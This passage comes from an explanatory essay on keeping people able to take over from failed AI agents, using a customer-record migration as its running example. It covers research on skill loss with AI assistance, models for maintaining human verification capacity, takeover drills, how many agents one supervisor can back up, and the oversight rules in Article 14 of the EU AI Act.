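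The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01), and the largest gap was in debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that solving these errors taught people how the library works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

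The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
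| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so more curious or capable people may have ended up in the higher-scoring groups. The approach of the quickest high scorers still seems worth trying, since they took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

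sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* objects that a quiz taken straight after the task measures immediate recall, and that a test a day or a week later might have given a different result. This is a serious limit for anyone interested in takeovers, which may come months after the learning. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, disputes the finding on speed. Many of the AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand, and he calculates that the others were 25 per cent faster than the people without AI. He accepts the finding on learning and considers it obvious.

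The result applies to experienced people learning something new as well as to beginners, since people without AI did better on average at every level of experience. Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, describes the participants as mostly junior in its summary, but 29 of the 52 reported at least seven years of coding.

Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which need less participation from the user than chat assistants do. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) offers some support for this. In the study it reports, Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Both groups used AI, so the study doesn't show how much either lost compared with working without it.

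People also rely on AI more when help is easier to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants could ask for help between two unaided tests. Easier access led participants to ask more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

None of this measures what happens over years of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning but not at the scale of real use, while usage data has the scale but records only what people do with skills they already have. It argues that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

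### Why a sensible company lets the skill go

A company could lose its people's skills even if nobody is careless. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that looks for errors with the help of an automatic checker that sometimes fails. People add evidence through their own skill, but practice reduces output. The organisation chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total cost, including the full harm from errors it misses.

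If reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of good work, they catch a share of the errors equal to

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{0.25 + K + G} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability, 0.25 is the evidence that untrained people have, $K$ is the skill the organisation has maintained and $G$ is the evidence from the checker. When the checker fails, $G$ drops to zero. With a strong checker ($G = 16$) and little skill ($K = 0.48$), the root is 4.09 and people and checker together catch 99.3 per cent of the errors. Without the checker, the root is 0.85 and people catch 21.5 per cent.

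| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Because of the square root, a little more skill hardly raises the result when $G$ is already large, so the organisation stops paying for practice. It starts rebuilding the skill as soon as the checker fails, but this takes time.

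Over a long period, the organisation with the strong checker misses an average of 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. It misses more only during outages, 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0. An organisation that wants to catch at least half the errors even in an outage has to choose that standard deliberately. Doing so adds about 15 per cent to its costs with the strong checker and nothing with the other two checkers.

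Promising to retrain people after a failure doesn't protect the first weeks. Suppose a team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each month without practice, and needs four months before new training has any effect. To get through the first four monthly decisions, it must start with

$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372,$$

or 37 per cent more skill than it needs on the day. Training that is already under way reduces the requirement, as does manual work during the outage if it keeps people in practice.

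All these figures come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. The result also assumes that human skill and the checker can largely substitute for each other. If people need skill to interpret what the checker reports, a better checker could make skill more valuable.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models the same trade-off from an employer's side. The firm decides how much to involve a worker who is less productive than the AI. More involvement lowers output now, but builds skill that the firm can use when the AI fails. If workers can't change jobs, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most to learn. If workers can change jobs, the firm may invest in the most skilled instead, since those workers prefer jobs that improve their skills. Some of the benefit then goes to whichever company hires them next.

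The model also separates how good the AI is when it works from how often it works. Greater reliability reduces the need for a fallback but leaves fewer chances to learn, so the firm may involve workers most when the AI mostly works and occasionally fails. Gan and Gan cite another model, by Bauer, in which a firm can show customers that it is competent by keeping skill in reserve, provided that it is liable for its mistakes. Both results are theoretical and don't show that firms behave this way.

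### Ways to keep in practice

The most direct method is to do some of the real work by hand. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Regulators already require recent practice in some jobs. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days. Practice can go unmeasured when the rules are looser. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged manual flying in 2013, but three years later its auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

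The kind of practice matters as much as the hours. Casner and colleagues think steering by hand while following the guidance bars probably isn't enough, because the computer still decides what to do. Running the agent's suggested commands one at a time would be similarly weak practice for a migration. The supervisor should choose the batches, predict the counts and decide what to do about a rejected row. Some workers may welcome such practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present.

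Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions, and one that shows change to learn to spot faults that develop over time. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. In medicine, a meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

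Software teams have an advantage here because they can easily copy the real system. A colleague could copy both databases, plant 400 duplicates and an incomplete batch, and ask the supervisor to find and repair them. Changing the faults each time would keep the supervisor from rehearsing the same few failures, as Casner and colleagues suspected airline pilots do in training.

Following along actively takes less time than doing the work. The supervisor could write down the expected row and customer counts before each group of batches and compare them with the result. Singh and colleagues mention similar measures, such as having workers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The evidence for this method is suggestive at best, consisting of the correlations with pilots' wandering thoughts and the high quiz scores of programmers who asked for explanations. Casner and colleagues wonder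 whether people can improve at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

Rotation spreads the manual work over a team. Gan and Gan name it among the established responses to automation but cite no study of its effect. Rotating the work among too many people could leave all of them only slightly familiar with it. If six people shared one manual task a month, each would have a turn every six months, longer than the four months after which the pilots in the 1971 study had forgotten much of their procedural knowledge. With three people, each would have a turn every three months.

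On-call specialists stay in practice because they handle takeovers for several teams. If five teams each need a takeover ten times a year, one specialist handles about 50, roughly one a week, and hardly needs drills. But a specialist from another team takes time to arrive and has a poor understanding of the task, for example knowing databases but not the particular migration. A good handoff record provides some of the missing context. One specialist also can't help every team immediately when a shared fault stops several teams' agents at once.

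### Working out a practice budget

A company can compare the hours that practice takes with the hours it saves. The figures here are invented:

- Two people act as backups, so that one can cover for the other.
- Each practises for two hours a month, and a colleague spends two hours a month preparing the exercises. Together that is 72 hours a year.
- Agents fail badly enough to need a takeover ten times a year.
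- A practised person finishes a takeover in two hours and a person out of practice in five.
- A practised person makes a serious mistake, such as deleting customers' only records, in 5 per cent of takeovers, and a person out of practice in 20 per cent. Each mistake takes 60 hours to repair.

Practice saves 3 hours per takeover in working time and 0.15 × 60 = 9 hours in avoided mistakes. Over ten takeovers, that is 120 hours for an outlay of 72. In general, practice pays if

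$$N(t + pL) > H,$$

where $N$ is the number of takeovers a year, $t$ the time saved in each, $p$ the reduction in the chance of a serious mistake, $L$ the loss from one, and $H$ the hours of practice and preparation. With these figures, the break-even point is six takeovers a year.

| Assumption | Hours saved | Hours spent | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | 72 | +48 |
| Only four takeovers a year | 48 | 72 | −24 |
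| Four takeovers, but a mistake costs 200 hours | 132 | 72 | +60 |
| Ten takeovers, but practice helps half as much | 60 | 72 | −12 |

As the agent improves and takeovers fall from ten a year to four, stopping practice becomes the better choice on budget grounds, as Gan and Gan would predict. The decision then depends on how often people make the rare, expensive mistake, which is the hardest number to know. A company would need to see about 75 takeovers by practised people and 75 by people out of practice to reliably detect a difference between mistake rates of 5 and 20 per cent. At ten takeovers a year that would take 15 years, so drills on a copy are a more realistic way to estimate the rates.

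The formula also overstates the value of practice when takeovers are very frequent, because someone who takes over every week gets enough practice from the failures.

### When a skill is not worth keeping

Some skills may not be worth the time it takes to maintain them. Goedecke argues that software engineers are paid to deliver working code, so an engineer who avoids AI to learn more may be worse at the job. He suggests that engineers may have to study separately from their work, as doctors do. He also points out that people who finish more tasks can learn more overall, even if they learn less from each. Someone who learns 75 per cent as much per task learns just as much overall by completing a third more tasks. Goedecke doesn't claim that this happens, and he suspects that nothing fully replaces working through code by hand.

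Gan and Gan reach a related conclusion from the other direction. Their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work, and the reserve of skill that an organisation needs can be small or even zero. Putting their exceptions together with the evidence on takeovers gives four conditions for letting a manual skill go:

- The work can stop safely for as long as it takes to get help.
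- Another system or an outside specialist can do it in time, and won't fail for the same reason as the agent.
- The company can afford the worst mistake that is likely to happen before the help arrives.
- People can judge whether the result is right without being able to produce it.

Suppose the company moves its customer records once every ten years. Keeping two people in practice for a combined 72 hours a year would take 720 hours to prepare for one migration. If the old system keeps running, the notices wait for approval, and a database firm can send someone the next day, the first three conditions hold. They would not hold if the company had promised every customer a notice by nine the next morning, because the specialist might arrive after the deadline.

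The last condition is harder to meet. If the supervisor can't write database commands from memory, another agent can easily write them. But to notice the problem or brief a second agent, the supervisor has to know that a row count can hide duplicates. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, which is close to this kind of judgement. It is uncertain whether people can learn to judge work they have never done. Gan and Gan allow that people might learn from exercises instead of routine work, but say that an organisation has to check this for each task.

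A company can also change its mind more easily in the first few years. While the person who ran the last manual migration still works there, retraining a colleague may take a few weeks of exercises on a copy of the system. Once that person has left, the company has to find an outside teacher and may have nobody who can tell whether the teaching is any good.

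## Testing the arrangement and deciding how many agents one person can back up

A company that has kept two people in practice still doesn't know whether either could rescue a failed migration. It can find out by making an agent fail on purpose on a copy of the systems and seeing how the task ends.

### What counts as a successful takeover

The company should judge a takeover by the end state of the task, because a fast response can still lead to a bad result. The migration succeeds if, by nine the next morning, the new system holds 40,000 different customers with correct details, each customer has had one notice, and customers' own changes have survived. Somebody should write this definition down before the drill, so that nobody adjusts it afterwards to fit the result.

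Signs of progress can mislead even when they are accurate. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* separates a robot's current effectiveness, such as its speed toward a target, from its overall effectiveness, which is best measured once the task is complete. A robot can approach its target quickly while driving into a dead end. Similarly, a supervisor can delete 400 rows as duplicates in five minutes when three of them were customers' only records.

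A good takeover doesn't always finish the task. The supervisor might halt the agent, describe the state correctly and call in a database specialist, with no harm to customers beyond a delay. It helps to record whether each takeover finished the task, stopped it safely or caused harm, and to decide beforehand whether a safe stop counts as success. It probably doesn't if customers were promised that the work would be done by nine o'clock.

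### Designing the drill

The practice exercise on copied databases can also serve as a drill if it uses a task the agent really does and a mail system that records notices instead of sending them. Somebody other than the supervisor should choose the fault. Bainbridge noted that simulations can give people experience of rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't.

The point at which the agent fails determines what the drill tests:

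| Point of failure | What the supervisor finds | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Early, after 2 of 80 batches | 1,000 customers copied, no notices sent | Empty the new system and restart with a better plan |
| Midway, after 40 batches | 20,200 rows for 20,000 customers, notices still on hold | Remove the 200 duplicates, correct the cause and resume |
| After an irreversible action | 9,000 notices sent, 500 of them to customers who haven't moved | Suspend the queue, copy those 500 customers first, then decide what to tell them |

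The early failure is a useful test because the best response is easy, which is to restart the task. A supervisor who spends two hours repairing 1,000 rows by hand hasn't noticed that a restart has no downside.

Some drills should come without warning. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over faster when they expected the request or had already taken over once. If the same person does a drill on the first Monday of every month, the results will probably make the arrangement look better than it is. A person's first attempt to handle a particular kind of failure is the closest to a real one, so the company should report first attempts separately from repeats.

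The supervisor also shouldn't have watched the run, and should be busy with their normal work when the alert arrives. Most supervisors don't watch closely in practice, and someone who has followed 50 batches already knows what they would have to work out in a real takeover. At least one drill should take place in the evening, when the colleague who knows the password has gone home.

Bainbridge called it a mistake to make the working agent fail more often to test supervisors and keep them alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

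Drills can have the same effect if supervisors confuse them with real failures. If an agent really fails ten times a year and the company runs 24 drills, the supervisor deals with 34 failures and may conclude that the agent is over three times as unreliable as it is. The company can prevent this by planting faults only in copies, telling the supervisor about each drill as soon as it ends, and publishing the count of real failures. Running fewer drills would be a poor solution, because Bainbridge also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

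### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | From the start of the fault until nothing changes any more | Two counts of rows and notices, taken two minutes apart, agree |
| Time to a correct description | Until the supervisor's written account matches the true state | 25,600 customers moved, 400 duplicates, 9,000 notices sent |
| Harmful actions | Count each action that causes damage or would have done so on the real system | Deleting a customer's only record, sending a second notice |
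| Final quality | Compare the result with the agreed end state | 40,000 customers with correct records and one notice each |

Testers should measure the time to halt from the start of the fault, because measuring from the alarm leaves out the time when nobody knew about the fault. Suppose the agent starts sending wrong notices at 14:00, the alarm sounds at 14:20, the supervisor opens the log at 14:22 and the queue stops at 14:26. The supervisor responded to the alarm in two minutes, but the halt took 26 minutes. At 50 notices a minute, the agent sent 1,300 in that time.

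The supervisor should write down the state of the task before changing anything. The organiser planted the fault, so they can check whether the description is right. If the supervisor wrongly writes after four minutes that 26,000 customers have moved, the clock keeps running, and the organiser learns that the row count misled the supervisor. The organiser should also count harmful actions, including those the supervisor noticed and reversed. Harmful actions are more common than ruined tasks, so they show weaknesses after fewer drills.

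### How many drills are enough

Suppose 20 drills all end well. If takeovers fail with probability $p$ and the drills are independent of each other, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

An arrangement that fails almost one time in seven could still get through twenty drills without a failure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 clean drills, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05 and $0.95^{58}$ is just over it.

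| Drills | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

If one drill fails, the company needs 93 drills in all, rather than 59, to show a failure rate below 5 per cent. Even a good arrangement will often need the extra drills, because one that truly fails 2 per cent of the time has only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 59 drills without a failure.

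The calculation also gives too much confidence if the same few people do all the drills. Suppose one supervisor in ten can't manage a takeover at all and the others always succeed. The chance of a clean record would be 0.2 per cent if 59 randomly chosen supervisors did one drill each, but 73 per cent if three supervisors did all 59 drills, because the company would have tested only three people. This is fine if those three are the only ones who will ever be on call, but the result doesn't show whether their replacements could manage a takeover.

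The drills also take a long time. At 24 a year, 59 drills take about two and a half years, and the agent will have changed by then. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps information between runs changes from week to week, even if nobody has announced a change. They reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluation, but left aside whether people can supervise agents, because answering that takes experiments with human subjects, which the practices don't cover. They recommend setting conditions under which aging evidence expires and making somebody responsible for what remains uncertain. A company could apply this by repeating some drills whenever it changes the model, the tools or the people.

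Software can test the mechanical parts far more often. A program could start a migration on a copy every night, trigger the halt and check that the row and notice counts stop. If the halt works 59 nights in a row, which takes about two months, that shows it fails less than 5 per cent of the time under those conditions. The few drills with people can then be used to test noticing, diagnosis and repair.

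### How many agents can one person back up?

All these drills test one failure at a time, but a supervisor may be responsible for many agents. Suppose one person backs up 12 agents, each of which fails once in an 8-hour day, and a takeover lasts 25 minutes on average. Takeovers then fill 12 × 25 = 300 of the 480 minutes, a load of 0.625. That leaves 180 minutes free, but if failures happen at random, there is a 62.5 per cent chance that the supervisor will be busy when the next one occurs.

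In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the supervisor can start is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{\text{load}}{1-\text{load}} \times \text{average takeover} = \frac{0.625}{0.375} \times 25 \approx 42 \text{ minutes}.$$

This approximation, called M/M/1 in queueing theory, treats failures as independent and takeover times as exponentially distributed, so many are short and a few are long. It also keeps the failure rate the same however many agents have already stopped, although a stopped agent can't fail again. If each agent instead fails once per 8 hours of running time, the chance of finding the supervisor busy is 52 per cent and the average wait is 24 minutes.

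| Agents | Load | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait if stopped agents can't fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 7 min | 4 min |
| 8 | 0.42 | 18 min | 12 min |
| 12 | 0.63 | 42 min | 24 min |
| 16 | 0.83 | 125 min | 43 min |
| 20 | 1.04 | Grows without limit | 76 min |

In both models, the wait rises much faster than the number of agents. Going from 8 agents to 16 doubles the load but makes the wait 3.5 to 7 times as long.

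Waits get longer when takeovers vary in length. If nine takeovers in ten last 10 minutes and the tenth lasts 160, the average is still 25 minutes, but the wait in the simple model rises from 42 minutes to 88 because the long takeovers delay all the agents queued behind them. Waits can be even longer when agents fail from a shared cause. If an expired password stops all 12 agents together and the supervisor deals with them one by one, the last one waits 11 × 25 = 275 minutes.

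A wait for the supervisor is tolerable only if the agent has stopped. An agent that keeps sending wrong notices for 24 minutes sends about 1,200 of them. The supervisor should therefore be able to interrupt one takeover to halt another agent, or an automatic check should halt it. Twelve halts at two minutes each take only 5 per cent of the working day.

Sharing the agents between supervisors also helps. If two people jointly back up 24 agents, each is as busy as before, but the wait in the simple model falls from 42 minutes to 16, because a failure has to wait only when both are busy. But each supervisor has to understand twice as many tasks, which may lengthen takeovers and offset part of the gain.

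### The fan-out formula from robotics

Researchers who study robots asked a similar question in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once. They calculate it from the neglect time, during which a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time that it then needs from its operator:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}.$$

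For the 12 agents, the neglect time is 480 minutes and the interaction time is 25 minutes, so the fan-out is 505 / 25 = 20.2. According to the table above, though, one person with 20 agents would be swamped. The formula assumes a perfect schedule, in which each agent fails just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one.

Olsen and Goodrich also warn against raising the neglect time for its own sake. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it achieves less in that time. Similarly, agents that copy records at half speed might fail half as often per hour. The formula would then allow almost twice as many agents, but together they would move about the same number of customers.

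Real supervisors also keep agents waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time to the interaction time:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1.$$

In the test, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones through two half-hour missions. Once an operator had selected a drone that needed help, it took an average of 81.5 seconds to send a solution. Drones waited 35.0 seconds while the operator dealt with another one, and an average of 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier mission and 72 per cent in the harder one.

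Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the harder mission by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of computer support. The drop was 36 per cent even with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The version that suggested schedule changes did badly because operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones in trouble. A supervisor absorbed in a difficult database repair could easily overlook the other agents too. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran faster than real time, so the percentages are rough.

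The wait in the corrected formula depends on how many agents there are, so the company has to find the number of agents at which the formula's result matches the number used to calculate the wait. With the waits from the table's last column, that number is about 11. If failures also go unnoticed for half an hour on average, it falls to about eight. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The supervisor would reach that level with the fourteenth agent.

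All of these numbers are upper limits for someone with no other job. A supervisor with 12 agents has 180 minutes left in the day, in pieces of unpredictable length, and many supervisors are expected to do their own work in that time. Measuring the limit is safer than calculating it. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. A company could run a similar test by planting failures and adding agents until the end states get worse.

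### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

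- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must also confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

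High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among them, and the National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Moving customer records to a new system is on neither list, so Article 14 would probably not apply to an agent doing that work, but it would apply to many agents that screen job applicants.

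None of this applies yet to either group. The obligations for the stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes, in its recitals, partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

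Article 14 doesn't require anyone to be able to finish the task by hand. The closest text is a recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, under which overseers should have the competence, training and authority "to carry out that role". That role is oversight, and the recital also describes helping overseers decide whether, when and how to intervene.

Reversing an output doesn't help when a customer has already read the notice. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules on oversight rarely address whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision point. A drill could test this for a particular team, and the halts and descriptions recorded during it would show whether the stop ends in a safe state and whether the overseers understand the system.

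The recent-practice rules for American reactor operators and airline pilots come closer to requiring manual ability. But they apply to licensed individuals whose work the regulator can define in advance. That is much harder to do for someone whose agent might move a database one week and draft contracts the next.
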